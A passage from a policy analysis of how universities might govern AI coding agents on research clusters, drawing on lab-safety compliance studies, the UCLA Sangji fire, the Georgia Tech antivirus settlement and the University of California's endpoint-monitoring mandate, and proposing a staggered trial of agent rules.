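The same survey suggests a limit on how much work would move. 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, and a machine with four of the faster GPUs that large experiments need cost about $85,000. A laboratory that depends on such GPUs can't easily take its work elsewhere. Small, quick experiments like the student's can move to a desktop, and a rule requiring approval for each step disrupts these most. So a ban would probably push the loops it most restricts off the cluster and leave the larger,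 slower projects there.

Surveys show that people readily use AI tools their institution didn't provide, but not why. In EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, a fall 2025 survey of 1,960 people working in the sector, 56% had used such tools for work. Only 15 of the people who had not used AI recently cited uncertainty about the rules. But these questions covered any AI tool, including chatbots that draft emails. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) asked specifically about coding agents, and 20% of 1,260 quantitative social scientists used them more than once a week. The company recruited them for a study that offered access to Claude, so the true share may be lower, and the published results don't show which machines the agents ran on.

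Moving an agent from the cluster to a laboratory server would not always make things worse, since an agent on an isolated server cannot harm the cluster's other users. The cluster is also not always the safer place for data. In a 2025 inventory, *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues), three of nine institutions listed no backup for their cluster storage. But moving the agent could leave the laboratory and people outside the university less safe if the laboratory's server has a fast internet connection, an administrator who has graduated and the only copy of somebody's data.

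### Counting processors and accounts

An inspector can check a chemical store by going to the room and comparing the bottles with a list. But the student's agent may have its harness on a laptop, its model in a company's data center, its training jobs on a cluster and its files somewhere else. An inspector who searched only one of these places would find only part of the experiment.

The processors and accounts are easier to find. The University of Washington's *Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) §200.313 Equipment and §200.439 Equipment* gives the federal rules, under which an institution must record the location and use of grant-funded equipment and check those records against a physical inventory at least every two years. UCLA is building a central, automated inventory of its networked devices, and its engineering school includes those bought with research grants.

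A rule for agents should therefore apply to any agent that uses university-owned hardware, university accounts, the campus network or non-public university data, wherever the agent runs. Kentucky's draft would give its CIO authority over access by AI, which could support such a rule for university systems. The rule would also cover agent software that users install themselves, which USC's settings don't control, although staff would still have trouble finding it.

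No university seems to have published a count good enough to settle the question of displacement. The Australian inventory is a useful start. Its organizers sent a standard template to the research computing facilities and counted 2,241 GPUs serving more than 6,000 researchers, but they included only clusters, not cloud computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) still relied on the 2024 survey of 50 researchers for its figures on academics' GPUs and cloud budgets, and that survey didn't count laboratory-owned machines separately.

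A university planning a strict cluster rule could list its laboratories' GPUs, cloud accounts and API keys before the rule takes effect. Six months later, it could compare their use and spending with those at a similar university that made no change. If agent jobs disappeared from the cluster while activity elsewhere stayed about the same, the rule would probably have reduced unattended work. If laboratory servers became busier and bills for model use rose, much of the work would probably have moved off the cluster. Personal accounts would not appear in these records, so the university would also need an anonymous survey asking researchers where they last left an agent running overnight and whose account it used.

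## Whether laboratories would comply, and what compliance would cost

Researchers who dislike a cluster's rules for agents can ignore them instead of moving their work elsewhere, and no university seems to have published figures on how many do. The closest evidence comes from chemical safety and computer security, where universities have spent longer trying to change how professors run their laboratories.

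### The fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano (Sheri) Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at UCLA, was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium, a compound that can catch fire on contact with air. The plunger came out of the syringe, the liquid burst into flames, and her synthetic sweater caught fire. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

University safety staff had inspected the laboratory two months earlier and told Patrick Harran, the professor who ran it, that its members were not wearing lab coats. Nobody fixed the problem, and the staff did not follow up. According to the state's investigation report, quoted in *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023), UCLA's safety office knew that researchers in virtually all of the university's laboratories routinely worked without protective equipment, and the office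 regarded this "as part of the culture".

In December 2011 prosecutors charged Harran and the university's governing board with willfully violating safety regulations. It was the first criminal case against a university professor over laboratory safety. The university settled in 2012 by accepting responsibility and agreeing to stricter practices on all its campuses. Harran settled separately in 2014, on terms that included 800 hours of community service and $10,000 for the burn center that had treated Sangji. A judge dismissed the charges against him in 2018.

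UCLA had started tightening its rules within weeks of the fire. Its safety classes had 3,327 participants in 2007 and 21,789 in 2012. Inspections rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 4,500 in 2012, and from 2010 some were unannounced. The University of California also expanded its written procedures to cover about 1,000 chemicals. UCLA made some of this easier for researchers by paying for protective equipment and building digital tools for training and record-keeping.

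Fear also gave professors a new reason to follow the rules. Safety officers at UCLA and UC Davis told Galasso and colleagues that many professors were "terrified", and that some had remarked that it could have been their own laboratory. An agent that deletes a dataset is unlikely to frighten anyone that much, so rules for agents will probably change behavior more slowly.

### What stricter rules cost chemists

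In a 2013 survey of 2,400 scientists by Nature and UCLA, a fifth reported that safety rules had reduced their productivity. Galasso and colleagues tested for this effect using the publication records of 592 University of California chemistry laboratories from 2004 to 2017.

The researchers had chemistry PhD students sort the laboratories into 512 "wet" ones, which handled chemicals or biological materials, and 80 "dry" ones, which did theoretical and computational work. The new rules applied to the wet laboratories and barely affected the dry ones. The researchers then compared how much each group's output changed after 2008, so that any change affecting all chemists equally, such as a general rise in publishing, would cancel out.

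After the fire, the wet laboratories published 0.28 fewer papers a year relative to the dry ones, a fall of about 3%. The researchers could not distinguish this from no change. Earlier research had linked the unexpected loss of laboratory equipment to a fall of about 15%, so even a real 3% fall would be small by comparison. Output dipped slightly between 2012 and 2015 and then recovered. That dip could also have been chance, but it would make sense if laboratories needed a few years to turn the new requirements into habits.

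Galasso and colleagues use a simple model to explain why safety work could either reduce or increase research. A professor puts effort into research, *r*, and safety, *s*. The combined burden of this effort is *s*²/2 + *r*²/2 + *ρsr*, where *ρ* measures how much each kind of effort gets in the way of the other. If each unit of research brings one unit of reward, the professor does best by choosing *r* = 1 − *ρs*. Safety work therefore reduces research effort when *ρ* is positive and increases it when *ρ* is negative, for example because fewer accidents interrupt experiments. With a *ρ* of 0.1, raising safety effort from 0.2 to 0.5 would lower research effort from 0.98 to 0.95, or about 3%.

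Rules for agents could both raise and lower *ρ*. The student has to spend time writing a plan, but she may avoid losing a week restoring files that her agent deleted.

The rules had a clearer effect on the most hazardous work. Among 42 wet laboratories at UCLA, the researchers identified the eight that had used dangerous chemicals most heavily before the fire. Compared with the rest, these eight then published 1.17 fewer papers a year that referred to dangerous chemicals, although their total output did not fall significantly. They also became more reluctant to try dangerous compounds that no UCLA laboratory in the data had used before. Laboratories that depend heavily on agents might react the same way, running as many experiments as before but avoiding the more adventurous ones, and a count of papers would not show whether they had given up anything valuable.

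The study does not directly show how burdensome rules for agents would be. It used computational groups as the unregulated comparison, and rules for agents would affect those groups most. Chemists in 2008 already worked with fume hoods, inspections and training, and the new rules added to these, whereas a computational group might have no safety routine and would have to build one.

The researchers also could not separate the effect of the rules from the effect of professors' fear of prosecution. And if students worked longer hours to keep up with both their research and the paperwork, publications would stay level despite the added burden on students.

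### Which laboratories broke the rules

UCLA's extra inspections could identify problems, but inspectors also need professors to act on them. A study in the Journal of Business Ethics examined how often professors did so at a large research university in the eastern United States. It covered 236 laboratories in nine departments, where inspectors recorded 5,057 violations between 2006 and 2010, ranging from untidiness to broken fume hoods and mismanaged chemical waste. The researchers also conducted 105 interviews with safety staff.

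Laboratories led by tenured professors had more violations. After the researchers adjusted for department, laboratory size, publications and the professor's background, tenure was associated with about 2.9 more violations a year, a large difference given that the average laboratory had only four or five.

Funding had a smaller effect. The researchers measured it on a logarithmic scale, and if they used natural logarithms, as is usual, a doubling of funding was associated with roughly half a violation more per year. Individual laboratories also had more violations as their funding grew, but the evidence for that pattern was weaker. If funding made no difference, chance alone would produce a result like it 5% to 10% of the time.

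These figures come from one university and from the first years of its safety system, and other campuses may differ. The researchers adjusted for how many people worked in a laboratory but not for how hazardous its experiments were. Well-funded groups may simply own more equipment that can fail an inspection. The interviews present only the inspectors' side.

Still, those interviews suggest why some problems lasted for years. The researchers sorted professors' responses into three kinds: denying that a rule mattered, disputing that there was a problem, and delegating the repair to a lab member without checking on it. One professor whose laboratory had the same violations for several years told his department's safety committee, "I didn't think they were important." He started asking questions and fixing things after the committee, which included other faculty, became involved. Another professor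 objected to receiving an email about violations from someone who was not a faculty member.

After repeated failures, the inspectors sent a letter threatening to close the laboratory and notify the federal agencies that funded it. Every professor who received the letter responded, even though the university had never closed a laboratory over safety violations.

Patient, in-person help could also improve compliance. One department head kept failing to complete his annual online training, so a safety coordinator sat beside him for two hours while he did it. The department head learned some things about chemical waste and suggested improvements to the handling of biological waste. A computing center could do the same for the few professors who ignore its messages about agents, but not for hundreds.

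Most faculty did not behave like the worst cases. But if rules for agents meet the same resistance, it will come disproportionately from professors with large grants, who can also afford the most GPUs. These professors will probably depend on students to run the agents and may never see a prompt or log.

### Antivirus software at Georgia Tech

A professor can also persuade the university to waive a rule. The Astrolavos Lab at the Georgia Institute of Technology did cyber-defense research for the US Air Force and DARPA, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, under contracts that required security measures. According to the Justice Department's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*, the laboratory did not install, update or run antivirus software until December 2021. The government alleged that, to satisfy the professor in charge, the university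 approved the laboratory's refusal to use the software, even though this violated federal requirements and the university's own policy.

The Record's *Georgia Tech settles with DOJ over allegations of lax cybersecurity* quotes a 2019 email in which a professor called antivirus software "a nonstarter". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that former employees claimed researchers who brought in large government contracts had the status of "star quarterbacks". The government alleged that the university had no campus-wide computer system, so the campus-wide security score it gave the Defense Department described a "fictitious" environment.

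Georgia Tech denied the allegations. According to Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, one of its main arguments was that the work was "fundamental research" and so exempt from the security requirements. The government disputed this, and the two sides settled in September 2025 before a court had decided who was right. The Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* states that nobody has determined liability. Under the department's *Settlement Agreement*, half of the $875,000 was restitution, and the corporation, which handles the university's research contracts, admitted nothing.

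If the allegations are true, Georgia Tech had a rule and staff who knew about the violation, but it gave in to a professor whose contracts it valued. Texas Tech's safety inspectors had similar trouble with professors, but two members of Georgia Tech's security team bypassed their superiors by suing under the False Claims Act, and received $201,250. The act lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

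This remedy is slow and narrow. The settlement came almost four years after the laboratory allegedly started using antivirus software. The research corporation paid the settlement, not the professor, although the agreement leaves open any claims against individuals. The law protects only the government's money, so it would not help a security analyst worried about the bird model of a student funded by a university fellowship.

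Universities will sometimes need to exempt a security laboratory from rules for agents, just as a laboratory that studies malware may need to keep antivirus software from deleting its samples. Someone who doesn't depend on the laboratory's grants should decide whether to allow the exemption. It should be in writing, specify what protection will replace the one removed, and expire after a fixed period.

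### The University of California's security mandate

In February 2024 the University of California's president, Michael Drake, ordered every campus to train all employees in cybersecurity, require a second login step for email, and install monitoring software on every machine covered by the university's standards by 28 May 2025. Most campuses used Trellix for the monitoring.

Under Drake's penalties, a campus that missed any target would pay 15% more for cyber insurance. A noncompliant unit could owe up to $500,000 toward the cost of a security incident caused by its noncompliance, and its head would need the chancellor's approval for merit raises.

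Steintrager (2024) sent Drake the faculty's objections in *Information Security Investment Plans*, on behalf of the Academic Council, the executive committee of the university's faculty senate. The senate's computing committee (UCACC) had learned of the mandate from rumors among IT staff, weeks after Drake sent it. Its members wanted evidence that the measures would prevent the attacks the university actually suffered, many of which came through outside vendors or tricked employees. They also asked what the mandate meant for computing clusters and for old computers that run scientific instruments and can't support new software.

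They also pointed out that Trellix could delete files and shut down a computer remotely without saving the work on it. A researcher with a long training run on her workstation would have good reason to worry that software meant to protect her data could do the same damage as a careless agent.

The penalty on raises caused particular concern because the university's definition of a "unit head" could include any professor with an outside grant. The committee warned that professors might apply for fewer grants as a result. In March, Drake (2025) promised more consultation and limited the term to deans, vice chancellors and people of similar rank. This was fairer to professors, who often don't control their department's computers, but the person deciding what to install on a laboratory's server also no longer faced the penalty.

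UCLA planned more direct enforcement. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Faculty have significant concerns about Trellix* (2025) describes a 5 May announcement that employees would have to install Trellix by 1 June to use certain critical applications, even on personal devices. The association complained that the software slowed computers and that the government might obtain the data it collected.

Opposition to Trellix spread quickly. CUCFA's *Pause Trellix and Form a Working Group to Explore Cybersecurity Solutions* (2025), a letter from the university's faculty associations, reports that hundreds of faculty had signed petitions and that Berkeley's senate had asked for a pause. The systemwide senate passed its resolution against the software that June. In July, Williams, the university's chief information officer, replied that the president remained committed to full implementation and that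 more than 600 colleges and universities used Trellix.

By October the campuses' chief information officers were reporting compliance above 90%, according to UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2025), a high rate for a measure the faculty had formally opposed. But the officers were reporting on their own campuses, and the figure combines all the security requirements, so it doesn't show how many professors' laboratories had installed the software. UCOP, the university's central administrative office, reported 100% coverage of its own machines by the deadline, but this is much easier to achieve in an administrative office than in a chemistry department.

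The rollout went relatively smoothly at Santa Cruz, where administrators consulted faculty from the beginning and granted exceptions to people who needed them. UCLA's administrators, by contrast, told faculty that their campus was the least compliant. Consultation may not explain the difference, because UCLA is much larger and its IT support is spread across many departments. But UCLA's plan to tie the software to critical applications evidently did not raise its compliance to the level of the other campuses.

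UCACC's December *Meeting Minutes* (2025) report that the rollout at Berkeley was slow and that the new president, James Milliken, had decided to pause systemwide messages about the software while he coordinated a response. At San Diego, the chief information officer attended every meeting of the faculty's computing committee, which helped build trust. By April 2026, every location had a way to request an exemption, according to UCACC's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

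The university eventually dropped Trellix but kept the requirement. It signed an agreement with CrowdStrike in July 2026 (UC Systemwide Procurement, *CrowdStrike*, 2026), and UCLA planned to complete the change by June 2027 (UCLA, 2026).

The faculty had a strong case against how the university introduced the rule. A professor may know better than the IT department whether new software will break a 15-year-old microscope, and the administration later adopted some of the changes the faculty had asked for. The case against monitoring itself is more mixed, because in December 2025 the committee's chair reported that the university's security measures had apparently detected and isolated a recent attack.

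The AAUP (2025), the national association of university professors, argued that forcing faculty to install the software violated academic freedom. This objection is stronger against software that scans everything on a professor's computer than against a log of an agent's commands on a shared cluster. A university could therefore expect less resistance to rules for agents if it recorded only what agents did, published who could read the logs, and deleted them after a fixed time.

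### What makes a rule hold

Support from senior people helps when professors respect or depend on them. The professor who had ignored inspectors for years listened to a committee of colleagues, and the University of California's mandate survived a formal faculty vote because two presidents kept it in place. But senior administrators can undermine a rule, as they allegedly did at Georgia Tech. A vice president who signs a policy on agents should agree not to waive it quietly for a well-funded laboratory.

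Financial penalties work best when they fall on the person who makes the decision. The inspectors' threat to contact federal funders affected the professor directly, but an insurance surcharge comes out of the campus budget, and a professor may never notice it. A computing center could reduce the computing time of a laboratory that repeatedly runs agents without a plan. It should use this penalty for refusing to follow the rules, not for accidents.

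Automatic enforcement treats everyone alike. A scheduler that rejects jobs without a time limit will reject a professor's job as readily as a first-year student's, and no junior employee has to confront the professor. USC's built-in blocks work this way for the agent programs it supports. UCLA's experience suggests that this method is harder to use on thousands of different laptops than on one cluster. Automatic enforcement also needs a quick way to get an exception, because blocking legitimate work gives researchers a reason to look for a way around the block.

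None of these cases tested one feature alone. At UCLA, for example, professors faced new inspections, new training and the fear of prison at once after the fire. Automatic limits seem the safest choice for a cluster, mainly because they depend least on the goodwill of the busiest professors. Money and senior backing matter more on a laboratory's own server, where the computing center can't install a block without the professor's cooperation.

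### A trial for agent rules

The paperwork for the student's overnight run might take less than five hours a year: two hours for a training course, an hour for her one-page plan, an hour for its yearly review, and 15 minutes for her PI to read and sign it. If a rule required someone to approve each job, she would lose most of a night's work every time. The burden of a rule may therefore depend much more on how often it makes an agent wait for a person than on the length of the form.

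These numbers are guesses, and no university seems to have run a trial to measure them. Galasso and colleagues' comparison of two groups before and after a change is a good starting point, which universities could improve on by choosing at random which laboratories start first. Half of the laboratories that run agents on a cluster would adopt the plan, the course and the PI's signature in January, and the other half in July. Both halves would use the same ready-made container from the beginning, so the trial would measure the burden of the procedures separately from that of the sandbox, and no laboratory would go without technical protection.

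Papers are published too slowly to be a useful measure over six months. The computing center could instead record how long jobs waited for approval, how many GPU hours went unused, and how often a stop condition halted a harmless run. Researchers could keep a brief weekly record of the time they spent on forms and training. Counting experiments would be less reliable, because an agent can submit hundreds of useless ones. The center should also ask each laboratory how many results it decided to keep.

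The trial would need many laboratories. A common rule of thumb for the number in each group is 16 × (*σ*/*d*)², where *σ* is the standard deviation of output across laboratories and *d* is the difference the trial should be able to detect. If *σ* is half the average output, detecting a 10% fall would take 16 × 5², or 400 laboratories in each group. Good records of each laboratory's output before the trial could reduce this to about 144 per group, or 288 in total, if earlier and later output had a correlation of 0.8. Few universities have that many laboratories running agents, so several universities would have to take part. A single campus could still learn how many hours the procedures took, because that doesn't require detecting a small change in research output.

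Staff could measure compliance by checking, without notice, whether each agent's actual permissions match its plan. They could report the results separately for tenured and untenured PIs and for large and small grants. The main comparison should include every laboratory in its assigned group, even those that ignored the rules. Excluding those laboratories might remove the busiest ones and make the rules seem less burdensome than they are. Staff could also use an anonymous survey to find out whether laboratories had moved agents to other machines.

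The universities should agree before the trial on what results would make them drop a requirement. For example, they might stop requiring the PI's signature for runs that can damage only their own output if it delayed the typical run by more than a day and laboratories without the requirement had no more accidents. Serious accidents would probably be too rare for the trial to show how well the plan prevents them, so universities would still have to judge that using incident reports and tests.
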